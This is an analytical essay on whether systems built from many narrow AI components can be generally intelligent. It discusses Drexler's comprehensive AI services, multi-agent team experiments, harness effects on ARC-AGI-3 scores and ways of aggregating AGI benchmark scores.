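| Common control | No, a person decides | One choice per request | Yes | Yes |
| Shared memory | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint training | No | No | No | No, each new program trains alone |
| Reports across parts | No | Can name the program it chose | Can list its steps but not explain them | Can list its steps but not explain them |
| Tasks that need several parts | Only with the person | No | Yes, if its programs cover every step | Yes, and it can sometimes build a missing part |

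The collection fails every test unless the person counts as part of it, and then most of the credit belongs to the person, who is generally intelligent without the programs. If a machine that picked programs at random replaced the person, it would have a one in twenty chance of choosing the right program for a simple translation. Getting from the Portuguese paper to the protein structure takes three correct choices in a row, so the chance would fall to one in 8,000. If the person stayed but lost all twenty programs, they could no longer predict protein structures, but they could still learn the new board game and try to calm the neighbours, neither of which the programs could do.

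The orchestrated system gives a different result. Replacing its planner with random choices would ruin it too, but the planner can do nothing without the programs. The system's ability to handle the Portuguese paper comes from the combination, and no single part has it.

### Whose abilities count towards the claim?

After Greg Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra that "we're there", Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and compares Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the years.

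A large part of that exercise is deciding which results are Astra's. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society treats the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but objects that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily Astra's. It likewise labels the evidence on Turing's imitation game as coming from earlier GPT models.

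This objection does not count against the claim that OpenAI's models are AGI taken together, which the wording of OpenAI's charter allows. But that claim requires showing that the models work together. If employees decide which model gets which problem and carry the results between models, the models are only a collection, and the employees supply the most important part.

### Where one system ends

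The best evidence about system boundaries comes from a single model that received two very different scores on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then win. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. The test comes from ARC Prize, whose definition of AGI, like François Chollet's account of intelligence, concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills.

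A model cannot play by itself. It needs a harness, which is the software that passes it each screen, sends back its moves and decides what it gets to remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two of them. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long histories instead of dropping them. The best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. These came from different settings for how much the model reasons, and the gap is wider at some settings than at others:

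| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9%. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit, because a weaker model with much the same help does far worse. In an experiment described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Astra's scores come from different games, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but a harness that produced the 99.9% by itself should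 have raised Sol's score much more.

OpenAI's explanation is that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own data fit this explanation. On the games Astra solved with both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, as one would expect if the model no longer had to repeat its reasoning.

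The adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It stores what Astra has worked out and returns it, whereas a chess program added to an ensemble brings in a skill that the rest of the system never had. There is therefore a good case for counting the adapter as part of the system, much as we count a person's memory as part of the person. The 99.9% is then the score of Astra with its memory software, and anyone who cites it as evidence of AGI is making a claim about that larger system. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. It also does not take the higher score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

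The later GPT-6.2 Astra narrowed the gap but did not close it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100% only with the provider adapter. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The boundary is harder to place when a model writes its own supporting software. In another ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize describes results obtained this way as the combined performance of the model and its tools. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes a similar case in a notoriously difficult dungeon game. In January, Kenny believed that a model could win only with a carefully handmade harness. In September,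 Astra wrote the entire harness itself and won on its third attempt.

These are real examples of what the extensible system does, except that the builder is a broad model. When a system makes its own tools, it seems fair to count them as part of it, because no outsider has contributed the skill. A tool that people make for a particular test is evidence of what those people can do. General-purpose software such as the adapter falls between these cases. Reasonable people may include it or leave it out, but they should make the same choice for every test. If they include the adapter for puzzles, a code interpreter for games and a stronger internal model for mathematics, the combined results describe a system that nobody has ever run.

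### Does a general system have to be an agent?

Another way to understand unity is that the parts together form an agent. Philosophers have worked on this question for groups of people, such as companies, courts and committees. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for anything to be an agent:

- It has states that represent how things are, as beliefs do.
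- It has states that specify how things should be, as desires do.
- It can process both kinds of state and act on them to bring the world closer to what it wants.

The simplest example is a small robot that rolls around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A group can also meet the conditions, but it must keep its views reasonably consistent, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose three programs vote on whether a company should sell a drug, and all accept that it should do so exactly when the drug works and is safe. A majority could vote that the drug works and a majority that it is safe, while a majority votes against selling it.

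| | The drug works | The drug is safe | Sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program B | Yes | No | No |
| Program C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each program's views are consistent, but majorities hold that the drug works, that it is safe, and that the company should not sell it. Other voting procedures can have the same problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives all members equal weight, and decides each statement by the same rule, using only the members' views on that statement.

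A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. It might vote only on whether the drug works and whether it is safe, and use those results to decide whether to sell it. The group would then decide to sell, although two of its three members disagree. List and Pettit see such cases as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right, since the group's view is no longer just a count of its members' views.

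The collection does not meet these conditions and is only a set of tools that an agent could use. The routed system hardly qualifies either, because it keeps nothing from one request to the next. The orchestrated and extensible systems come closer. While they work on a task, the shared memory represents facts, the plan represents a goal, and the system acts on both. However, the facts they store can be inconsistent. If one program records that a protein comes from a mouse and another records that it comes from a human, a planner that only matches inputs to outputs will not detect the contradiction.

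Agency of this kind is not enough for general intelligence, as the cylinder robot shows, and it doesn't seem necessary either. A system could answer any question in science, law or everyday life better than the best human experts, yet do nothing between questions and have no aims of its own. It would be odd to deny that such a system was intelligent, though it might not be "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires. If answering well counted as an aim, many ordinary programs would be agents too. Legg and Hutter's definition refers to an "agent", but in a sense loose enough to include the routed system.

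List and Pettit's concern with consistency still applies. A system that fails to detect contradictions between its parts will make mistakes on tasks that draw on several parts, whether or not it has desires.

### Is a unity rule arbitrary?

Suppose two systems pass all four Metaculus tests with the same scores. The first is one large network, and the second is four networks with a router. Under the unity rule, only the first could count as weakly general. To anyone who defines intelligence by performance, this looks like prejudice, because both systems performed equally well.

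The defence of the rule is that the boxes have behaved alike only on the tests given so far. Twenty skills make 190 possible pairs, and no examiner will try them all, let alone longer combinations, so knowing how a system works helps to predict how it will do on the rest. If the four networks share nothing, the second box will probably fail when asked to describe in words what it is doing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, or to turn one of the game's rooms into a mathematics problem, while a single network trained on all four tasks has at least some chance of succeeding.

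This is a good reason to treat unity as evidence, but that evidence can mislead. The critics' imaginary network, trained only on four tasks, might fail the same combinations as the four separate networks. An ensemble with a good planner and a shared memory might pass many of them. Outsiders also often cannot inspect how a system is built. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that little is known about how Astra works and says this makes him less confident about what it can and cannot do.

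A better version of the Metaculus rule would test combinations of skills directly. The examiners would keep a list of tasks that each need several skills, choose some at random, and allow no human help or new parts from the developers once the test had begun. The routed system would fail at once. The orchestrated system would pass whenever its twenty programs covered the steps, and the extensible system would do somewhat better. If an ensemble kept passing as the combinations became stranger, the fact that it was built from narrow components would no longer be a reason to expect it to fail. Only people who, like Ned Block, think that intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers, even when the answers are always good, would still object.

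## Could narrow components together cover every task?

An ensemble can keep passing tests that combine skills only if its components cover those skills and work together reliably. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the most detailed case that components could cover every task. Drexler calls his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS), where a service is a task that a program performs for a person or another program. In this model, general intelligence is a property of the whole set of services, so no single program has to have it.

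Drexler bases his case partly on an analogy with companies. A chemical company can do things that no individual can, because some of its employees know organic chemistry, others finance and others engineering. They can learn these subjects separately, since the subjects have little to do with one another. In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all of human knowledge. But every specialist in a company is also a generally intelligent person, which weakens the analogy. A chemist who receives a nonsensical budget will notice and ask about it, while a narrow program would process it anyway. Drexler's technical argument doesn't rely on the comparison.

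### Matching tasks to services

We can picture all tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a kind of task that no service can do yet. The space needs many dimensions because tasks differ in many ways, such as their subject, the form of the answer and how quickly the client needs it.

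Drexler thinks this picture could also be a working mechanism. Neural networks already represent images, sentences, molecules and products as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training gives similar things similar vectors. Two kinds of things can even share a space, so that a photograph of a dish ends up near its recipe. Drexler proposes doing the same with tasks and services:

1. An encoder, which is a trained network, turns the task into a vector q. The numbers reflect the kind of work, the subject, the output and any constraints.
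2. Each service i already has its own vector kᵢ. Joint training adjusts the two kinds of vector so that the distance between a task and a service predicts how well the service will do.
3. Software compares q with the vector of every service. A common measure is cosine similarity, cos(q, kᵢ) = (q · kᵢ) / (|q| |kᵢ|). The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors.
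4. The task goes to the service with the highest similarity, or to several that score well.

Suppose the vectors have only three entries, for language, molecular biology and games. A request to translate the abstract of a paper about proteins might have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). If the translator is at (1, 0, 0), the structure predictor at (0, 1, 0) and the chess program at (0, 0, 1), the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the system chooses the translator. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries, but the search is still fast. Drexler cites a 2017 algorithm that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor.

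The service nearest to a task may still be unable to do it. A newly invented board game would be close to the chess program, which cannot play it, so the software also has to detect when a task is outside a service's range. Tasks with several parts cause a different problem. A request to predict a protein's structure from a paper in Portuguese might fall halfway between the translator and the structure predictor, neither of which can do it alone. Something has to split the request before the search begins. Drexler expects high-level services to do this by delegating to narrower ones, but finding the nearest vector does not explain how they would work out where to split it.

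### Filling the gaps

In Drexler's model, when no existing service covers a task, other services make a new one. The first kind uses metalearning, in which a system learns how to learn a whole family of tasks. Such a system covers a very broad range of tasks, but its first use on a new task is slow and takes a lot of data and computing power, because it has to train something new. An existing service for a similar task can make this easier. For the new board game, the chess program's design might suit the new player too, or further training might adapt the chess program itself.

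If metalearning fails, a deeper layer of AI research services searches for new network designs, training methods and data. These services cover an even broader range of tasks but require even more resources, and they also delegate parts of their work.

Drexler concludes that Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a system built from many narrow components, is generally intelligent as a whole. He starts from the claim that "general intelligence is equivalent to general capability development". A computer system can gain an ability by building a separate program, which leaves the builder unchanged. This may seem more like making a tool than learning, because people learn inside their own heads, but Drexler sees no reason to treat it as a lesser form of learning. General intelligence requires the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of abilities, which he equates with CAIS's capacity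 to develop and apply an indefinitely broad range of services. The one difference he sees is that CAIS does not have to be a unitary agent, and his argument about safety depends on that difference.

If he is right, the collection, the routed system and the orchestrated system are not generally intelligent, however many programs they contain, because they cannot fill a gap. Only the extensible system might be generally intelligent, but as noted earlier, a builder that could fill most gaps might not count as narrow.

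Drexler's argument does not require every part to be narrow. His report refers to developing new services "both narrow and broad". The argument is a good reason to think that general intelligence can be spread across many programs, but it leaves open whether all of them can be narrow.

### Drexler's view after language models

The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that a single general system would be more complex than a set of services.

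Drexler also found support for his view in the way developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which made the models cheaper and more reliable. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. He now considered the task-space picture rather flat, and thought stable patterns of delegation were closer to what developers were building.

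In the 2019 picture, breadth comes from combining many specialised services, whereas in the 2023 picture developers often start with a broad model and make specialists from it. Products such as GPT-5 and Perplexity's Computer fit the later picture because they organise already broad models into a set of services.

### Twenty skills and their combinations

Twenty components can form 1,140 different sets of three, or 6,840 sequences if the order matters. Testing each component separately does not show that the components in any particular set work together.

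A protein sequence in a paper, such as MKTAYIAKQR, looks like a long meaningless word. A translation program that drops it, or "corrects" it to a real word, may still produce excellent translations by ordinary measures. But a second program that extracts sequences from those translations will fail, even if it is excellent at extraction, because the sequence is no longer in the text it receives.

A shared format solves part of the problem. Connecting each of twenty programs directly to every other takes 380 one-way links, while a common format needs only a converter for each program. The next program can then read the message, but the message may still lack information it needs. Many of the 1,140 possible sets of three programs are useless, and nobody has to check whether chess, translation and protein prediction work together. But a system meant to cover every task will receive requests for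 combinations that nobody thought to test.

A task that combines several others is a separate task, so a system's narrow components can fully cover each individual task without covering the combination.

### How errors build up

Suppose each component does its job correctly 95% of the time, each handover between components also succeeds 95% of the time, and all failures are independent. A chain of n components has n − 1 handovers, so the probability that everything works is

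P(n) = 0.95^(2n − 1)

For three components this is 0.95^5, or 77%. For ten it is 0.95^19, or 38%.

A single system that works through many steps also accumulates errors. If it completes each of ten steps with 95% reliability and has no handovers, it succeeds 60% of the time. The handovers therefore account for 22 of the 62 percentage points that the ten-component chain loses.

Checking each step and retrying failures can recover most of the loss. If a perfect check follows every component and handover, and a failed step gets one independent retry, the chance of success at each step rises from 95% to 99.75%. If the check detects only half of the failures and raises no false alarms, the chance rises to about 97.4%.

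| | Three components | Ten components |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 77% | 38% |
| Checks that detect half of failures, one retry | 88% | 60% |
| Checks that detect every failure, one retry | 99% | 95% |

These gains depend on the second try being independent of the first. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so running one again repeats the mistake. The system then needs a different program or a different version of the input. Good checks are also harder to build for some tasks. A few lines of code can confirm that a chess move is legal, but checking a translation requires competence in both languages, and noticing that a fluent answer misses the point of a question requires understanding the question. Checking can make a long chain reliable, but for open-ended tasks the checker may need the breadth that the components lack.

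### Does the planner have to be general?

The same worry applies to the part that assigns the work, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a version of it about the human mind. A narrow program can learn to sort familiar requests among twenty components, since this is only a classification problem. Sorting every possible request is harder. For example, someone who writes "my neighbour's tree is killing my roses" might need gardening advice, a lawyer or help with a difficult conversation.

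Recognising the right specialist is easier than doing the specialist's work. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist without being able to treat heart disease, although the receptionist has to understand what the patient says.

Splitting a task is harder than routing it. The planner in the orchestrated system only matches outputs to inputs, which is enough for the Portuguese paper because the user asked for a structure. But if the user asks why a drug fails in some patients, without mentioning protein structures, the planner would need some knowledge of biology to infer that comparing two protein structures might help.

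*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to coordinate specialist models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The language model first split a request into tasks and recorded which ones depended on others. For each task, software filtered the available models by type and ranked them by number of downloads, and the language model then chose one based on short descriptions. The specialists ran, and the system passed their results to any later tasks that needed them. Finally, the language model wrote an answer based on the results. In one example, the system found a person's pose in a picture, generated a new picture with the same pose, and produced a spoken description of the new picture.

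The researchers tried three language models as the controller and asked human experts to judge the results on 130 requests. The system resolved 6.9% of them with Alpaca-13b, 15.6% with Vicuna-13b and 63.1% with GPT-3.5. The controller also wrote the final answers, so planning does not explain the whole difference, but access to specialists was clearly of little use without a capable model to direct them. GPT-3.5's success rate was also close to the product of the rates for its individual steps. The experts judged 78% of its plans and 84% of its model choices to be reasonable, which multiply to 66%.

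Even people who argue for specialist models tend to use a general model to coordinate them. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) describes a medical system in which specialist models analyse data such as electrocardiograms. Its orchestrator is built on general language models and can refer uncertain cases to human clinicians.

A year before HuggingGPT, DeepMind tried to do without a planner. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) introduced Gato, which used one network with 1.2 billion parameters for 604 tasks. They converted words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into a single stream of tokens, and trained the network to predict the text and actions in it. The network identified the task from the context, which often began with a demonstration.

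Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. This breadth reduced its skill somewhat. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a specialist version trained only on Atari did better than humans on 44. Gato was a single general system, but it learned its control tasks mostly by copying the recorded play of many specialist agents.

HuggingGPT used a broad planner, and Gato had no separate planner, so neither shows that a narrow planner would be enough. The results from HuggingGPT suggest that a narrow planner would not be enough for open-ended requests. It may be enough in a restricted field, where users ask for known outputs from known inputs.

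### Teams of agents

Most recent experiments on whether many parts outperform one use teams of language models. These models are broad, and often every member of a team is a copy of the same model. The experiments therefore test coordination and provide little evidence about narrow components.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison, testing single agents against four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers together. Centralised teams had an orchestrator to coordinate the agents, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches. The comparison covered 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total token budget,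 so a team could not score higher just by doing more work.

| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
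| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because its parts can be done separately. One agent could read the news, another the company's official filings and a third could look at the company's operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The *Minecraft* tasks involve making an object in steps that each depend on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the stone and made the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, and used up its budget on messages. The figures for software engineering and command-line tasks are less certain, since each configuration attempted only 20 of them.

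Teams also stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, which was the study's most robust finding. The best models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models are much stronger, so a team would probably add less on these tasks today.

Results from Kim and colleagues support the earlier point about checking. They report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams, whose orchestrator checked the work, amplified them only 4.4 times. However, these figures estimate the extra computing caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The teams' error rate on whole tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

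One result in the study seems to contradict HuggingGPT. In centralised teams doing web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, for all three companies' models. So a planner may not have to be the best model in the system, at least for this kind of task. However, the study did not test a narrow planner, since even the weak orchestrators, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are broad language models.

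*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rises and then falls as agents are added, while the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of agents. An ensemble of thousands could not work if every component had to communicate with every other. Drexler's design avoids this problem because each task involves only the few services that match it.

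### Can a group be more than its members?

Better performance alone does not prove that a group has abilities its members lack. Ten agents might beat one simply because the best of ten answers is usually better than a single answer. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter criterion. They divide the information that two parts, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y into four amounts:

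I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The left side measures, in bits, how much knowing both parts reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Redundant information is available from either part, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, if two coins are tossed and Y is whether they match, one coin reveals nothing about Y, but both together determine it, so the entire bit of information about Y is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They add that the parts must differ in some way, because identical parts that act identically provide only redundant information. Twenty specialists easily meet that condition, while ten copies of one model need something to make them behave differently.

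*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for synergy with a guessing game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies could not see each other's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they had to take on different roles without discussing them.

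There were 200 groups in each of three conditions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a personality and life story, and some received these along with an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of Riedl's tests measured

S = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

where V(t) is the group's error in round t and Xₖ(t) is agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's error predicts its next error better than all the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

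After correction for bias, S was typically above zero in all three conditions. In a separate version of the test, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. The agents settled into more distinct roles when they had personalities, and even more distinct ones when they also had to think about the other agents.

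None of this made the groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both different roles and a shared aim. Riedl deliberately did not compare groups with a single agent, which could find the number by repeatedly halving the range. In preliminary games, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. A group can therefore be measurably more than its members and still do worse at the task than one member would alone.

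### Specialists against generalists

A few experiments come closer to testing narrowness. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compared a general language model with specialist models for chemistry and cosmology. The general model usually did better in every field, including the specialists' own, although it had only half as many parameters as the chemistry model. The comparison involved just three models, but it shows that a model labeled as a specialist isn't necessarily better in its field than a general one.

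A robotics comparison gave the opposite result. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compared one control model trained on 100 tasks with a bank of models, each trained on some of those tasks. The shared model succeeded in 27.2% of attempts and the bank in 40.6%. The bank was a routed system, since a fixed list assigned one model to each attempt. The gain did not come from specialisation alone, because the researchers had also used earlier results to select the best saved version of each model and the best settings for running it. The list covered only the 100 known tasks, so the system never had to interpret an unfamiliar request or handle a task that no model covered.

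Specialists can also be a step towards a general system, as they were for Gato. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used robot planners that had each trained in a single environment as teachers for one planner with nine billion parameters. The combined planner could outperform the specialists, mostly on long tasks, where one would expect the most trouble because more steps can fail. Unlike the bank of control models, these planners decide what the robot should do next and leave the movements to other programs. The two results are consistent with breadth helping with planning and specialisation helping with precise control.

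*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) gave ten broad models the same 157 robot planning tasks. The best single model, OpenAI's Astra, completed 126. A perfect router, one that always chose a model that could complete the task if there was one, would have raised the total to 142. Adding only Gemini 4 Argon to Astra would have raised it to 137, so Argon accounts for 11 of the 16 tasks that the other nine models could add. Each model attempted each task once, so some of these gains may be luck, and Astra might also have completed a few more tasks with ten attempts. No model completed the other 15 tasks. These are gaps in Drexler's sense, and better routing among the same ten models would not fill them.

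## Can a score tell general ability from a set of specialisms?

Testing a system task by task shows where its gaps are, but people who want to know how general it is usually add up the results. The total can hide whether the system has general ability or a set of specialisms. A system made of nine excellent specialist components may get a higher total than one that is fairly good at everything, and a small change in how the results are combined can reverse the order.

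### Ten domains, ten points each

The best-known total is the AGI Score, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The g factor, at the top of the model, is a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between tests. Below it are broad abilities such as reasoning, and below those are dozens of narrow ones such as spatial scanning. The AGI Score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

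| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the length of a warranty in a product manual | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
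| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story read two days earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name as many round objects as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

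These scores are out of date, since today's best models are far stronger than GPT-5, but newer scores are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) used the same scores. At least one gap has narrowed. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback and dropping it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this item to ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions on which GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

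GPT-5 answered the questions in "Auto" mode, with its router on, so its 57% is already the score of a routed system, although the models in that system are broad.

In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other tests, which would justify giving reasoning extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, so they weight all ten domains equally. Their caution especially suits systems built from separate components, because a chess program's skill doesn't predict the quality of a translation program in the same system.

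The score also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists sixteen broad abilities from earlier psychological work and counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI Score treats them as two. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

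Still, Aguilera Briones points out that fixing the list in advance prevents a system from passing on a favourable subset of abilities, because nobody can drop an awkward domain after seeing the results. But the definition counts a system as broad if it covers the listed domains, even if it cannot carry its skills over to new conditions.

### Strengths that hide gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to compensate for a missing ability in another and so appears more general than it is. Their main example is memory. A language model with a large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, can read an entire codebase and discuss it as if it had worked on it for years, but it has to read everything again in the next session. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a job takes weeks and the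 material no longer fits in the window.

Search tools can also hide gaps in a model's abilities. They compensate for its unreliable recall of facts from training, and they make it easier to overlook that it has no lasting record of its own experience. Unreliable recall may remain a problem even with the tool. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because the tools drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found invented answers for more than 17% of queries.

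To prevent such substitutions, the AGI Score tests memory storage in a new session with external tools switched off. In one test, the system reads a 3,000-word story and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, answers questions about the plot. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any credit for storage.

For an ensemble, it is hard to say what counts as an external tool. Every program the planner calls is a tool, and banning them all would leave nothing to test. If the system kept its shared memory between sessions, it could store a phone number on Monday and return it on Wednesday, which is one of the storage tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that real long-term memory might take the form of a module, such as a small set of extra weights that the system keeps adjusting as it gains experience. But the system must also be able to use what it has stored when a new task calls for it, and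 a planner that only matches inputs to outputs would often fail to identify an old note as relevant.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. They say an AI that scores 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total. But their total does not follow the engine analogy, because it is a sum in which each point counts the same, whichever domain it comes from.

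### Making weak domains count for more

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains but replaces the average with a family of power means. If sᵢ is the score in domain i and n is the number of domains, the power mean is

Mₚ = ((1/n) · Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one:

- At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average.
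- At p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of all n scores multiplied together.
- At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

Fourati then averages the results over every p from −1 to 1:

area score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

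GPT-5 falls from 58% on the ordinary average to 24% on the area score, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. (Fourati uses 58% for GPT-5, which also appears in some copies of the abstract of *A Definition of AGI*, but the final version gives 57%.) GPT-5's geometric mean is only 16%, almost entirely because of its zero for memory storage. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 out of 100 for storage and is otherwise unchanged. By the formula, its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

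Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Fourati notes, as outside support for the model's 24% score, that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities and can be close by coincidence.

A worked example shows a more serious problem. Suppose an ensemble of nine specialists scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, while a rival scores 60 in all ten. The ordinary average puts the ensemble ahead, 90 to 60. The geometric mean of the ensemble's scores should be zero, because multiplying anything by zero gives zero. To avoid this collapse, Fourati replaces every zero with a small positive number, the floor. The rival scores 60 under every mean, but the ensemble's result depends on the floor:

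| Floor, in points out of 100 | Ensemble's geometric mean | Ensemble's area score | Rival, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 16 | 37 | 60 |
| 0.0001 | 25 | 38 | 60 |
| 1 | 63 | 56 | 60 |
| 2 | 68 | 61 | 60 |

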